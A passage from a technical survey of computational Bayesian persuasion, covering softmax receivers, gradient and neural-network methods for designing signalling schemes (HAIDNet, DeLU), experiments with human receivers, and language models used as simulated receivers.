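The receiver loses little by using a softmax response. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) proves a bound for a broader class of games. For a softmax receiver with $n$ actions, it limits the loss to $(\ln n)/\beta$, which is at most 0.07 with two actions and $\beta=10$. The sender can lose far more, because the receiver errs most often near a decision boundary, where optimal schemes put their posteriors.

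The smoothed payoff of a scheme is

$$J_\beta(\varphi)=\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\sum_\sigma\varphi(\sigma\mid\theta)\sum_a P_\beta(a\mid\sigma)\,v(a,\theta).$$

In the letter example, a recommended student is strong with probability $1/(1+2q)$, so hiring one has an expected payoff of $(1-2q)/(1+2q)$. The employer therefore hires a recommended student with probability

$$h(q)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(1-2q)/(1+2q)}},$$

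and the professor's smoothed payoff is

$$J_\beta(q)=\frac{1+2q}{3}\,h(q)+\frac{2(1-q)}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta}}.$$

The last term comes from rejected students whom the employer hires by mistake. It is below 0.00004 at $\beta=10$, and without it the slope is

$$J_\beta'(q)\approx\frac23\,h(q)-\frac{4\beta}{3(1+2q)}\,h(q)\big(1-h(q)\big).$$

The first term is the gain from recommending more students, and the second is the loss from making each recommendation less convincing. Against a true best responder, the second effect is absent everywhere except at $q=1/2$, where it arrives all at once. Smoothing spreads it over a range of $q$, so the gradient can balance it against the first. The two terms cancel when

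$$1-h(q)=\frac{1+2q}{2\beta},$$

so at the best $q$ the employer turns down about 8 percent of recommended students when $\beta=10$ and about 1 percent when $\beta=100$. Solving numerically, with the small last term included, gives the following:

| $\beta$ | Best $q$ | Chance that a recommended student is strong | Smoothed payoff at best $q$ | Payoff of that $q$ against a best responder | Smoothed payoff at $q=1/2$ |
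|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.172 | 0.744 | 0.426 | 0.448 | 0.423 |
| 10 | 0.304 | 0.622 | 0.493 | 0.536 | 0.333 |
| 100 | 0.456 | 0.523 | 0.631 | 0.637 | 0.333 |
| 1,000 | 0.493 | 0.503 | 0.661 | 0.662 | 0.333 |
| Best response | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The exact optimum does badly under the smoothed objective. At $q=1/2$ the employer is indifferent, so a softmax employer hires only half of the recommended students, however large $\beta$ is. The smoothed optimum avoids this by keeping a margin from the decision boundary, on the side where the employer strictly prefers to hire recommended students. A true best responder therefore follows every recommendation, and the scheme earns more against it than against the softmax employer. The optimality gap is 0.13 at $\beta=10$, 0.03 at $\beta=100$ and 0.005 at $\beta=1{,}000$. For large $\beta$ it shrinks roughly in proportion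 to $(\ln\beta)/\beta$.

### When the smoothed optimum approaches the exact one

Duboscq and de Gournay prove a general version of this convergence. As $\beta$ rises, the best smoothed schemes approach an exact optimum if every action the receiver takes at some belief is its only best choice at some other belief. Much the same condition makes tie-breaking harmless.

Their counterexample has two equally likely states. The receiver gets 1 for taking the first action in the first state and 0 otherwise, while the sender gets 1 whenever the receiver takes the second action. Under full disclosure, the receiver is indifferent in the second state, and the sender earns 1/2 if the receiver breaks the tie in the sender's favour. A softmax receiver instead chooses each action with probability 1/2 in that state at every $\beta$, so the sender's best smoothed payoff tends to 1/4 as the softmax approaches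 a best response. The sender cannot avoid this even split with a small change to the scheme, as the professor does in the letter example by lowering $q$ slightly, because no belief makes the second action strictly better for the receiver.

The theorem is about the best scheme at each $\beta$. Gradient ascent may not find it.

### Choosing the sharpness

A low $\beta$ makes the objective easy to climb but inaccurate. At $\beta=1$, the professor's smoothed payoff stays between 0.417 and 0.426 for every $q$ from 0 to 1, so the choice of scheme barely affects it. Whether a given $\beta$ is low depends on the scale of the receiver's payoffs, since multiplying them all by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025) use a softmax receiver to protect schemes against sampling error, and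 find that $\beta$ values below 30 significantly distort the objective in one of their four-state games.

A high $\beta$ brings back the plateau and the drop. Suppose the search starts at $q=1$, where the professor recommends everyone. The slope there is −0.12 at $\beta=10$, which is enough to move $q$ towards better values. At $\beta=100$ it is about $-1.5\times10^{-13}$, so a step size of 0.1 would leave $q$ practically unchanged, which is known as the *vanishing gradient* problem.

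Near the drop, the gradient explodes instead. At $q=1/2$ the slope is −1.3 at $\beta=10$, −16 at $\beta=100$ and −166 at $\beta=1{,}000$. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) states that the softmax probabilities change at most $\beta$ times as fast as the expected payoffs that go into them. Steep slopes force the search to take small steps. Near the best $q$, gradient ascent converges only if the step size is below about 0.25 at $\beta=10$, 0.03 at $\beta=100$ and 0.003 at $\beta=1{,}000$.

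Duboscq and de Gournay recommend $\varepsilon=10^{-2}$, or $\beta=100$, as a compromise when payoffs are of order one. If that is not sharp enough, they start with a low $\beta$ and raise it in stages, beginning each stage from the previous solution. The early stages move the search off the plateau, and the later ones remove most of the bias. In the letter example, a search that starts at $q=1$ with $\beta=10$ reaches 0.304. With $\beta$ raised to 100, the slope at that point is close to 2/3, and the search continues to 0.456. A third stage at $\beta=1{,}000$ takes it to 0.493.

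### Starting points and local optima

Smoothing does not rescue a search that starts from a completely uninformative scheme in which every signal has positive probability. All posteriors then equal the prior. A small change in the scheme moves probability from one signal to another, and because the receiver responds to both in the same way, the gains and losses cancel to first order. The gradient is exactly zero at every $\beta$. (The start at $q=1$ escapes this only because it never uses the signal "reject".)

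This matters in practice because of how programs usually represent a scheme. Duboscq and de Gournay use a second softmax to turn unrestricted numbers into signal probabilities, so the search needs no constraints. Setting all those numbers to zero at the start, an obvious default, gives every signal the same probability in every state. Starting from random numbers instead makes the probabilities differ.

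Random starts also help with local optima, which smoothing doesn't remove. Some are harmless, like the second peak in the letter example, where the two words swap meanings, but others are much worse than the best scheme. In Duboscq and de Gournay's hardest test, a ranger tells a hunter something about where two deer are, hoping to keep the hunter out of three protected cells in a nine-cell territory. There are 81 states and nine actions, and three signals are enough to keep the hunter out almost always. Duboscq and de Gournay ran their algorithm, a quasi-Newton method that estimates curvature as well as using the gradient, from 100 random starts for each of several settings. With a high $\beta$ and few signals, it often ended at very bad schemes. Allowing more signals than the optimum needs improved the results, and so did raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10,000 in ten stages.

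Extra signals probably help because each one lets the search place another posterior. In an example with three voters, where the optimum needs three signals, the algorithm also found that optimum with six or nine. The surplus signals either fell out of use or became copies of others.

The hunter problem tests the search method but does not show that the method is needed. A solver can easily handle the corresponding linear program, which has 729 variables and 72 obedience constraints, without random starts.

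Probine and colleagues had mixed success on even smaller problems. They generated 100 random games with four states and four actions and ran projected gradient ascent at several values of $\beta$. It converged at every value in only about 60 of the games.

Sinha's algorithm is for Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. It runs from ten random starts, sharpens the smoothed response by raising the equivalent of $\beta$ from 1,000 to a million, and then picks the run that does best against the follower's exact response. That last step is worth copying in persuasion, because a scheme can score well under the smoothed objective even if it lies just past a point where the sender's true payoff drops.

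Sinha's guarantee does not apply to persuasion. It ensures that the chosen strategy comes as close to the optimum as desired when the smoothing is weak enough, provided that at least one run finds the global maximum of the smoothed objective and that the follower's exact response changes continuously with the leader's strategy. Persuasion violates the second condition because the employer's response jumps at $q=1/2$. However sharp the softmax response is, it cannot be close to the employer's response both just before and just after the jump.

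### Softmax as a model of a receiver who errs

So far the softmax response has been a computational device whose errors are unwanted. Economists use the same formula, called *quantal response*, to describe people who make mistakes but make serious ones less often. Yu and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment where online workers decided whether to buy products of uncertain quality. The best-response model predicted 56 percent of decisions correctly, while a model with distorted beliefs and a softmax choice predicted 74 percent.

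If the receiver really behaves this way, the smoothed objective is the true one, and $q=1/2$ is a poor scheme. In *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, Feng, Ho and Tang (2022) work out what the sender should do when the receiver has two actions, such as hiring and not hiring.

They first show that a linear program still exists. The receiver's probability of acting depends only on $\delta$, the difference between its expected payoffs from the two actions. If we label each signal with the $\delta$ it produces, the probability of acting after that signal is a constant, and the sender's payoff is linear in how often each state sends each signal. The possible signals now form a continuum, but restricting $\delta$ to a fine grid of values gives an ordinary linear program that approximates the full problem. So with two actions, even the smoothed problem does not require gradient search. With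 $n$ actions, the grid would need $n-1$ dimensions, which soon becomes impractical.

Two signals are no longer enough in general, because merging signals that lead to the same best action can now change the receiver's behaviour. Suppose the employer would lose 0.2 by hiring a mediocre student and 1 by hiring a weak one, both kinds are equally common, and $\beta=10$. If the professor identifies each kind, the employer mistakenly hires 12 percent of the mediocre students and almost none of the weak ones, or 6 percent overall. If the professor sends the same "reject" signal for both kinds, the expected loss from hiring is 0.6 and the employer hires only 0.25 percent of these students.

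Feng and colleagues prove that when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, the best scheme is a *censorship* scheme. It pools the states in which the receiver has most reason to act into one signal and reveals each of the others exactly, except that one state may be pooled with some probability and revealed otherwise. Direct schemes can be worse by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of states. The letter example has only two states, so the schemes with parameter $q$ are already censorship schemes, and the best values of $q$ in the table are optimal among all schemes. The table also illustrates their theorem that the sender should reveal more to a less rational receiver.

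The sender may not know $\beta$. In *rationality-robust* design, the sender looks for one scheme that does reasonably well at every $\beta$, and judges a scheme by the largest ratio, over all $\beta$, of the best possible payoff to the scheme's payoff. When the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, Feng and colleagues prove that the optimal censorship scheme for a fully rational receiver has a ratio of at most 2. The pooled signal leaves the receiver at worst indifferent, so the receiver acts on it at least half the time, and no scheme can more than double that. In the remaining states, both this scheme and the best scheme for a less rational receiver reveal everything.

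They also show that the factor of 2 is tight. The letter example comes close to it with $q=1/2$, where the ratio is 1.5 at $\beta=10$, 1.9 at $\beta=100$ and 1.98 at $\beta=1{,}000$. In this example, a small margin does much better than the guarantee. With $q=0.45$, the professor gets at least 80 percent of the best payoff at every $\beta$, and 95 percent against a true best responder. Feng and colleagues leave open whether some other scheme can always beat the factor of 2.

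No such guarantee is possible when the sender's payoff depends on the state. In an example from Feng and colleagues, there are two equally likely states, and the receiver loses 1 by acting in the first and 2 by acting in the second. The sender gets 1 if the receiver acts in the second state and nothing otherwise. Every scheme's ratio is unbounded, even if the sender knows that $\beta$ exceeds some minimum. However, a rational receiver would never act here, so the sender profits only from mistakes. At $\beta=10$ no scheme earns more than about 0.00002, so the sender loses almost nothing by using a scheme with a bad ratio. Feng and colleagues also show that, for two states, a guarantee is possible if $\beta$ is large enough and the sender knows it to within a factor of $K$. Some censorship scheme then achieves a ratio that grows only linearly with $K$.

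## Neural networks that map a problem instance to a signalling scheme

The gradient methods described so far solve each persuasion problem from scratch. An alternative is to train one neural network on many random problems, so that it can take the numbers defining a new problem and immediately output a scheme. Researchers had already used this approach to design auctions before Yu and colleagues applied it to persuasion in 2023 with a system called HAIDNet.

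### How HAIDNet works

A problem *instance* is a prior and the two payoff functions. With ten states and ten actions, an instance has 210 numbers, consisting of ten prior probabilities and a hundred payoffs for each side. HAIDNet passes these numbers through three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The network then outputs the probability of each signal in each state.

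Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 random instances and compute the network's scheme for each.
2. Apply Bayes' rule and a model of the receiver to get the probability of each action after each signal.
3. Average the sender's expected payoff over the batch.
4. Change the network's weights by a gradient step that raises this average.

If $w$ stands for the weights and $\varphi_w(I_i)$ for the network's scheme on instance $I_i$, the loss to minimise over a batch of $B$ instances is

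$$L(w)=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}J_\beta\big(\varphi_w(I_i);I_i\big),$$

where $J_\beta$ is the smoothed sender payoff, computed with that instance's prior and payoffs. Nobody has to solve the training instances first, because the loss depends only on how well the network's own schemes do. This makes the method usable on problems that have no fast exact solver.

The receiver model stays fixed during training and can be any differentiable function. For a rational receiver, Yu and colleagues use a softmax response. Starting with a sharp softmax worked badly, so they raise its sharpness $\beta$ from 10 to 1,000 over the first 100 passes through the data and then keep it there. Training makes up to 1,000 passes through 102,400 instances, which takes up to 100,000 gradient steps. The softmax caused larger errors on problems with several states and actions, so for those they train three networks in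 turn, reweighting the instances each time, and combine the results.

HAIDNet has no obedience constraints. In training, a scheme that puts a posterior on the wrong side of a decision boundary is penalised only by a lower payoff, so the scheme for a new instance is not guaranteed to be persuasive.

### Accuracy on new instances

Yu and colleagues tested each trained network on 1,000 new instances. They drew the priors and the receiver's payoffs at random, but the sender's payoffs were the same in every instance of a given size. With two actions, the sender got 1 for one and 0 for the other in every state. With more actions, the payoffs were evenly spaced from 0 to 1.

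| Test setting | HAIDNet | Exact optimum | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 states, 2 actions | 0.741 | 0.745 | 0.004 |
| 10 states, 2 actions | 0.820 | 0.869 | 0.049 |
| 2 states, 10 actions | 0.662 | 0.696 | 0.034 |
| 10 states, 10 actions | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.067 |
| 50 states, 50 actions | 0.917 | 0.955 | 0.038 |
| 15 receivers of a public signal, 2 states | 0.662 | 0.684 | 0.022 |
| 17 receivers of a public signal, 2 states | 0.616 | 0.650 | 0.034 |

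These payoffs look close to the optimum partly because a sender does fairly well even without optimizing its scheme. In the single-receiver tests, full disclosure and no information should each give an average payoff of 0.5 by symmetry, and random schemes usually scored close to that. With two states and two actions, HAIDNet achieves about 98 percent of the possible improvement over a random scheme. This falls to 87 percent with ten states and two actions, and to 84 percent with ten of each.

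Part of the shortfall comes from poor generalisation. With ten states and two actions, the gap is 0.020 on instances from the training set, compared with 0.049 on new ones. More training data might help, and generating it would take little compute, since a program can draw random instances without solving them.

The single-receiver tests measure accuracy on problems that exact methods handle easily. When there are two actions and the sender always wants the same one, sorting the states solves the problem. The sender recommends that action in every state where the receiver gains from it, then adds the other states in increasing order of the receiver's loss until the expected losses equal the expected gains. Even the largest test, with 50 states and 50 actions, is a linear program with 2,500 variables and 2,450 obedience constraints.

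Yu and colleagues do not state whether they computed the test payoffs with the softmax receiver or an exact best responder. At $\beta=1{,}000$, the softmax receiver picks the better of two actions at least 99 percent of the time when their payoffs differ by 0.005 or more. The choice of receiver therefore matters only very close to a decision boundary, which is where good schemes put their posteriors. In the letter example, a professor who recommends 50.1 percent of weak students earns 0.18 against the softmax employer and nothing against a best responder. If the test payoffs were computed with the softmax receiver, schemes that fail in this way could still have scored well.

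### Eighteen receivers

For public signalling with 18 receivers, HAIDNet was much faster than computing the exact optimum. Yu and colleagues computed that optimum with a linear program whose number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of receivers. Solving the program took 4.8 seconds per instance with ten receivers, about four minutes with 15 and more than 23 hours with 18. HAIDNet took 67 minutes to train for 18 receivers, and then 0.35 seconds per instance.

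However, the exact method used for comparison is unnecessarily slow. All these tests have only two states, so a posterior is a single number $p$, and each receiver acts when $p$ reaches some threshold. The sender's payoff is then a step function of $p$, and its concave closure gives the optimum. Take two receivers with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, a prior of 0.4, and a sender whose payoff is the fraction of receivers who act. Splitting the prior into posteriors of 0 and 0.5 makes one receiver act 80 percent of the time, for a payoff of 0.4. Splitting it into 0 and 0.8 makes both act half the time, for a payoff of 0.5, which is optimal.

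With 18 receivers, only 20 posteriors matter: the receivers' 18 thresholds, plus 0 and 1. A linear program that chooses their weights has 20 variables, and an ordinary solver can solve it in a fraction of a second. The NP-hardness proof for public signalling does not apply here, because it uses a separate state for every receiver. A test with many receivers and many states would show whether the network helps on the hard cases, but Yu and colleagues did not run one.

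### Instances of different sizes

Each HAIDNet network accepts only one size of problem, so Yu and colleagues train a network for the largest size and pad smaller instances, for example with dummy receivers who never act. Padding receivers works moderately well. On instances with two receivers, a network for up to ten has a gap of 0.038, compared with 0.012 for a network trained on two. Padding states and actions works less well. On instances with three states and two actions, a network for up to five of each has a gap of 0.111, compared with 0.007 for a network trained on that size.

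A network designed around the symmetries of the problem might do better. Reordering the states reorders the rows of the optimal scheme in the same way and changes nothing else. A fully connected network has to learn this from examples, and ten states can be listed in more than 3.6 million orders. In an *equivariant* network, reordering the input always reorders the output to match. Its layers share weights across positions, so the same network can process instances of different sizes.

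*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) uses such networks to design games with two to sixteen actions per player. One network takes a problem and outputs the rules of a game, such as payments to the players. A second network, trained beforehand, predicts the equilibrium of that game. Gradients pass back through the second network to train the first, as they do through the softmax receiver in HAIDNet.

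The tasks are contract design, machine scheduling and the construction of games with a given equilibrium. In all three, the designer changes the players' payoffs and not what they know, so none is information design. In a footnote, Thoma and colleagues mention a possible extension to *Bayes-correlated equilibria*, which describe the outcomes an information designer can bring about, but they do not carry it out.

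Thoma and colleagues scored their designs with both the equilibrium network and an exact solver, and the difference was large. In one version of the contract task, the employer's average gain was 0.25 according to the equilibrium network but only 0.05 according to the exact solver. They suggest that the design network may have been exploiting errors in the predicted equilibria. The same can happen in persuasion whenever a sender optimises against an imperfect model of the receiver.

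### Receivers who are people

Exact methods for unusual receivers, such as the one in *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver*, need an explicit rule for how the receiver chooses. HAIDNet can also use a rule that another neural network has learned from people's decisions.

Yu and colleagues compare the learned rule with a behavioural formula from *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design* (2021), by two of the same researchers, Tang and Ho. The formula combines two kinds of error. The receiver first replaces the correct posterior $\mu_\sigma$ with the mixture $\gamma\rho+(1-\gamma)\mu_\sigma$, where $\rho$ is a reference belief, and then makes a softmax choice with sharpness $\beta$.

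For two states and two actions, they derive the best scheme when beliefs are undistorted ($\gamma=0$). Let $p(\mu)$ be the probability that the receiver takes the sender's preferred action at posterior $\mu$. If the prior is low enough for persuasion to help, the sender splits the prior between the posteriors 0 and $\bar\mu$, where $\bar\mu$ is the point at which a line from $(0,p(0))$ is tangent to $p$. This point satisfies $\bar\mu\,p'(\bar\mu)=p(\bar\mu)-p(0)$. If the receiver gets 1 for matching the state and 0 otherwise, $\bar\mu$ is about 0.68 at $\beta=5$, whereas a receiver who best responds needs a posterior of only 0.5.

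Tang and Ho then tested both kinds of error on 400 online workers. A computer picked one of two urns with known probabilities and drew a ball from it. The workers saw the ball's colour, knew the mix of colours in each urn, and guessed which urn it came from. About half the workers faced a prior of 0.4 for urn X, and the rest faced 0.2. The researchers chose the mixes so that a red ball produced the same posteriors, from 0.2 to 0.9, in both groups.

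The two groups of workers guessed differently, although Bayesian workers would have guessed alike. The share choosing urn X rose gradually with the posterior, whereas best responders would have switched abruptly at 0.5. In the group with the higher prior, a sender who wanted workers to guess X would have done best with a posterior between 0.6 and 0.7. The formula's squared prediction error was about 40 percent of the best-response model's in one group and a third in the other.

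In the buying experiment mentioned earlier, Yu and colleagues showed workers the result of an imperfect product inspection, along with its error rates. In the first phase, 100 workers made 20 decisions each under random inspection schemes. On decisions held back for testing, the three receiver models had the following accuracies:

| Receiver model | Share of decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
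| Bayesian best response | 0.562 |
| Tang and Ho's formula | 0.735 |
| Neural network | 0.770 |

The formula accounts for most of the improvement, although it has only a few parameters. The network learned from about 1,200 decisions, and its advantage might grow with more data.

In the second phase, 200 new workers were each randomly assigned to one of four kinds of scheme:

| Scheme | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff |
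|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.489 | 0.663 |
| Optimal for a best responder | 0.524 | 0.634 |
| Optimal for Tang and Ho's formula | 0.621 | 0.565 |
| HAIDNet with the learned receiver | 0.667 | 0.532 |

HAIDNet's schemes earned the sender 27 percent more than the theoretically optimal schemes. Yu and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but they report no significance test comparing HAIDNet with the formula.

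The theoretically optimal schemes barely beat random ones. One reason is that they leave buyers indifferent, as the optimal recommendation letter does. Another may be that the workers saw every probability rounded to the nearest tenth. Suppose 40 percent of products are good and the buyer gains equally from buying a good one and refusing a bad one. The optimal inspection then passes two thirds of bad products. Rounding that to 0.7 lowers the chance that an approved product is good from 0.5 to 0.49, so even a perfectly rational buyer would refuse. A scheme that makes approved products worth buying by some margin is less vulnerable to rounding, which could account for part of HAIDNet's advantage.

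The sender also earned less than the learned model had predicted. Yu and colleagues trained a scheme-designing network against each of five versions of the receiver network. They picked the scheme-designing network with the highest simulated payoff, 0.726, but it earned only 0.667 with real workers. Choosing the highest simulated payoff tends to favour schemes whose payoffs the receiver model overestimates, much as in Thoma and colleagues' contracts.

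HAIDNet's schemes gave buyers the lowest payoff of the four, 16 percent lower than the schemes designed for a best responder and 20 percent lower than random schemes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate model of people makes it easier to exploit their mistakes. They propose, but do not test, a constraint that would keep the receiver's payoff from falling far below what it would be under schemes designed for a rational receiver.

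### Allowing for errors in the receiver model

A sender can prepare for several plausible receiver actions instead of relying on a single prediction. *Learning-Based Robust Bayesian Persuasion with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Bang and Malikopoulos, 2025) studies a receiver who has private information and may form beliefs incorrectly. Its neural network takes the receiver's observation, the signal and the whole scheme as input, and outputs a probability for each action. The network does not estimate the receiver's beliefs, which cannot be determined from actions alone.

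*Conformal prediction* turns these probabilities into a set of plausible actions. Suppose that the network assigned a probability of at least 0.2 to the receiver's actual action in 90 percent of held-out decisions. For a new signal, the set then contains every action with a predicted probability of at least 0.2. If new decisions come from the same process as the held-out ones, the set includes the true action about 90 percent of the time, even if the network is poor, though a poor network produces larger sets. The sender chooses the scheme with the highest expected payoff, assuming that the receiver always takes the action in the set that is worst for the sender.

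The difficulty is that choosing a new scheme changes the process. If the data come from scheme $\hat\varphi$ and the target coverage is $1-\alpha$, Bang and Malikopoulos bound the coverage under another scheme $\varphi$ from below by

$$1-\alpha-2\Delta_{\text{TV}}-\Delta_{\text{mech}}-\Delta_{\text{cal}}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{TV}}$ measures how much the frequencies of signals and private observations change, $\Delta_{\text{mech}}$ measures how much the receiver's reaction to the same signal changes, and $\Delta_{\text{cal}}$ measures how much the network's average error changes.

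The middle term is a serious problem for persuasion, because a receiver who knows the scheme reinterprets its signals when the scheme changes. If the professor in the letter example raises $q$ from 0.49 to 0.51, signal frequencies change by just over one percentage point, but a best-responding employer switches from hiring every recommended student to hiring none. Then $\Delta_{\text{mech}}=1$, and the bound falls below zero. Bang and Malikopoulos recommend collecting new data under the most promising schemes and recalibrating.

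They tested the method in simulations of a power grid that is stable, critical or unstable. A central controller signals to a local operator, who can run the grid normally, curtail it or shut it down. The simulated operator has a distorted prior and updates beliefs only approximately. The controller's average payoffs over 20 simulations were:

| How the controller designs the scheme | Average payoff |
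|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the operator | −7.3 |
| Conformal prediction sets | −8.9 |
| Classical worst-case optimisation | −11.8 |
| Assuming a Bayesian operator with no private information | −15.4 |

The conformal method closes about four fifths of the gap between the naive approach and full knowledge. Its prediction sets contained the true action 88.2 percent of the time on data from the original scheme, slightly below the 90 percent target, and 94.8 percent of the time after recalibration under the new scheme.

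The formal guarantee for the sender's payoff is much weaker than these results. It is the worst-case payoff over the prediction sets, minus $\alpha$ times the range of possible payoffs. The controller's payoff normally ranges from $-800$ for running an unstable grid to $10$ for the best outcome, so with $\alpha=0.1$ the subtracted term is $0.1\times810=81$, several times larger than any of the average losses.

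Other papers do not fit a receiver model to data. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) bounds the sender's payoff against any receiver who approximately best-responds, including softmax receivers. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) cites HAIDNet but replaces the learned model with a simple mathematical model of naive and sophisticated receivers to prove explicit guarantees.

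### Language models as stand-ins for receivers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use a language model to simulate the receiver. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) use one to predict the effect of *framing*, meaning a message, such as an advertising slogan, that is the same in every state but still influences what people believe. The language model estimates the belief $\mu_c$ that a person forms after seeing framing $c$. A linear program then finds the best scheme, using $\mu_c$ in the obedience constraints and the true prior in the sender's payoff.

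In the letter example, suppose a flattering description of the university raises the employer's prior that a student is strong from 1/3 to 0.4. The professor can then recommend two thirds of the weak students instead of half, and the professor's payoff rises from 2/3 to 7/9.

Dütting and colleagues prove that the sender's optimal payoff changes continuously with the belief if the sender adjusts the scheme to match. If the scheme stays fixed, a small change in belief can make the payoff drop suddenly. An error in the language model's estimate can have the same effect. For example, if the employer's prior is really 0.39 and the professor plans for 0.4, the employer hires nobody. To prevent this, Dütting and colleagues tighten the obedience constraints by a small margin, which lowers the sender's payoff by an amount roughly proportional to the possible error.

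A test of these estimates used a real outdoor brand's slogan and product description. A fashion-conscious customer could consider the products chic or functional, and durable or not, which gives four combinations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each estimated the probabilities of these combinations ten times. For comparison, 55 people judged which combination in each pair such a customer would find more likely, and a statistical model converted their answers into probabilities. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to these probabilities, and Claude's put the four combinations in the same order.

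The researchers then had language models write new slogans and improve them over several rounds, using GPT-5.2's belief estimates and the linear program's payoffs as feedback. The new slogans eventually scored higher than the original text. But the 55 people had judged only the original, and a search for high scores may find slogans whose effect GPT-5.2 overestimates.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated receiver an explicit rule for updating its beliefs. One rule is the mixture with a reference belief that Tang and Ho used. Another, from the economist David Grether, makes the posterior proportional to $\varphi(\sigma\mid\theta)^b\,\mu(\theta)^a$. Bayes' rule is the case $a=b=1$, and a receiver with $a<1$ gives too little weight to the prior. An employer with $a=1/2$ and $b=1$ would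 follow the professor's recommendations up to $q=0.71$, which would give the professor a payoff of 0.80.

The test cases come from criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A prosecutor reveals evidence over three rounds, and a language model in the role of the court reports its belief that the defendant is guilty. Large models could approximately follow belief-updating rules described in the prompt, but small models could not. Reinforcement learning reduced the small models' belief errors by 26.5 percent on rule parameters outside the training range.

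These simulated receivers are also useful for training language models as senders. Cheng and colleagues found that small models trained against a variety of receivers changed beliefs 2.5 to 12 percent more than models trained only against Bayesian ones, even when the receiver was GPT-5-mini. But the belief errors measure how well a simulated receiver follows a given formula, which may not describe how real jurors or customers behave.

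## Learning a sender's discontinuous payoff function, with several senders

We can train a neural network to predict the sender's payoff, including its drops, instead of smoothing the receiver's response. The sender tries many random schemes and records the payoff from each. The network learns from these records, and we then search for the scheme with the highest predicted payoff. This network takes a scheme for one fixed problem and outputs a predicted payoff, whereas HAIDNet takes a problem and outputs a scheme. The sender needs no formula for the receiver's behaviour, because the recorded payoffs already reflect it.

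### Why ordinary networks blur the drops

Many networks consist of *ReLU* (rectified linear) units. Each unit computes $x$, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the *bias*, and outputs $\max(0,x)$. A network of these units computes a continuous function made of linear pieces. The professor's payoff in the letter example also has linear pieces, but it drops from 2/3 to 0 at $q=1/2$. Any continuous approximation of it is therefore wrong by at least 1/3 somewhere near that point.

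A ReLU network can confine the error to a narrow range by replacing the drop with a steep ramp. *A Unified DeepONet Framework for Logarithmically Stable Infinite-Dimensional Inverse Problems* (2026) uses such ramps to approximate piecewise-constant functions. In persuasion, however, the optimum lies right beside the drop, so the error can fall on it. Suppose the fitted payoff is correct up to $q=0.45$ and then falls in a straight line to 0 at $q=0.55$. It predicts 0.32 at the true optimum, where the professor earns 0.67, and 0.25 at $q=0.51$, where the professor earns nothing.

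The search would choose $q=0.45$ here, which lowers the sender's payoff only slightly. But if the samples nearest the drop are at 0.48 and 0.53, a ramp from 0.52 to 0.53 fits both perfectly. The search then chooses $q=0.52$, and the employer hires nobody.

### A separate constant for each piece

In *Deep Contract Design via Discontinuous Networks*, Wang, Dütting and colleagues (2023) built a neural network whose output can jump. They used it for contract design, in which a principal promises a payment for each possible outcome of a job and an agent then picks the action best for itself. The principal's payoff is linear in the payments as long as the agent's action stays the same, but it can jump when the agent switches actions. They prove that the best contract always lies on a boundary between two of these linear pieces.

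Their *discontinuous ReLU* (DeLU) network uses the *activation pattern*, a list of which hidden units have a positive sum. Inputs with the same pattern form a region with flat sides, on which a ReLU network is linear. In a DeLU network, a second network takes the pattern as input and outputs the bias of the last layer, so each region gets its own constant and the function can jump where the pattern changes.

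Two hidden units are enough for the letter example. They compute $\max(0,q)$ and $\max(0,q-\tfrac12)$, with output weights 2/3 and −2/3. Below $q=1/2$, only the first unit is active, and a bias of 1/3 gives the correct payoff $\tfrac13+\tfrac23q$. Above $q=1/2$, both units are active, and a bias of −1/3 gives 0. An ordinary network would have to use the same bias on both sides.

Because a DeLU network is linear on each region, a linear program can find the best contract in each one, and comparing these contracts gives the best overall. A network with $N$ hidden units can have up to $2^N$ regions, so for larger networks Wang and colleagues search only the regions that contain sampled contracts. They also developed a gradient method that stays inside each region. It cut search time by 50 to 90 percent but found contracts about 8 percent worse.

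In tests with up to 256 actions and 100 outcomes, Wang and colleagues trained each network on 50,000 random contracts. DeLU's contracts earned 28 percent more than those from a ReLU network and 24 percent more than the best contract in the training data. By these averages, searching the ReLU network was slightly worse than using the best training contract. DeLU's contracts typically earned between 87 and 97 percent of the exact optimum, depending on how the agent's costs were generated.

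A DeLU network must still put its edges in the right places. With samples at 0.48 and 0.53, it could put the professor's drop anywhere in between. Wang and colleagues argue that training should align the edges, since a misplaced edge beside a large drop causes large errors. However, small changes in the weights leave the pattern unchanged at almost every sample, so the jump doesn't directly affect the gradient in a way that shows which way to move the edge. In most of their problems, more than 80 percent of sampled points on a true edge were also on a DeLU edge, and payoffs were higher where this share was higher. Where alignment was poor, it helped to stop the search as soon as moving closer to the fitted edge no longer raised the payoff.

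### Why several senders need curved pieces

A sender's payoff is linear on each piece when the other senders' schemes are fixed. But a search for an equilibrium has to vary all the schemes, and the payoff then contains products of their probabilities.

Suppose two professors write to the same employer about the same student. Both always recommend strong students, and they independently recommend weak ones with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$. A missing recommendation proves that the student is weak. A student with two recommendations is strong with probability $1/(1+2q_1q_2)$, so each professor, who gets 1 per hire, earns

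$$J(q_1,q_2)=\begin{cases}\tfrac13+\tfrac23q_1q_2 & \text{if } q_1q_2\le\tfrac12,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } q_1q_2>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

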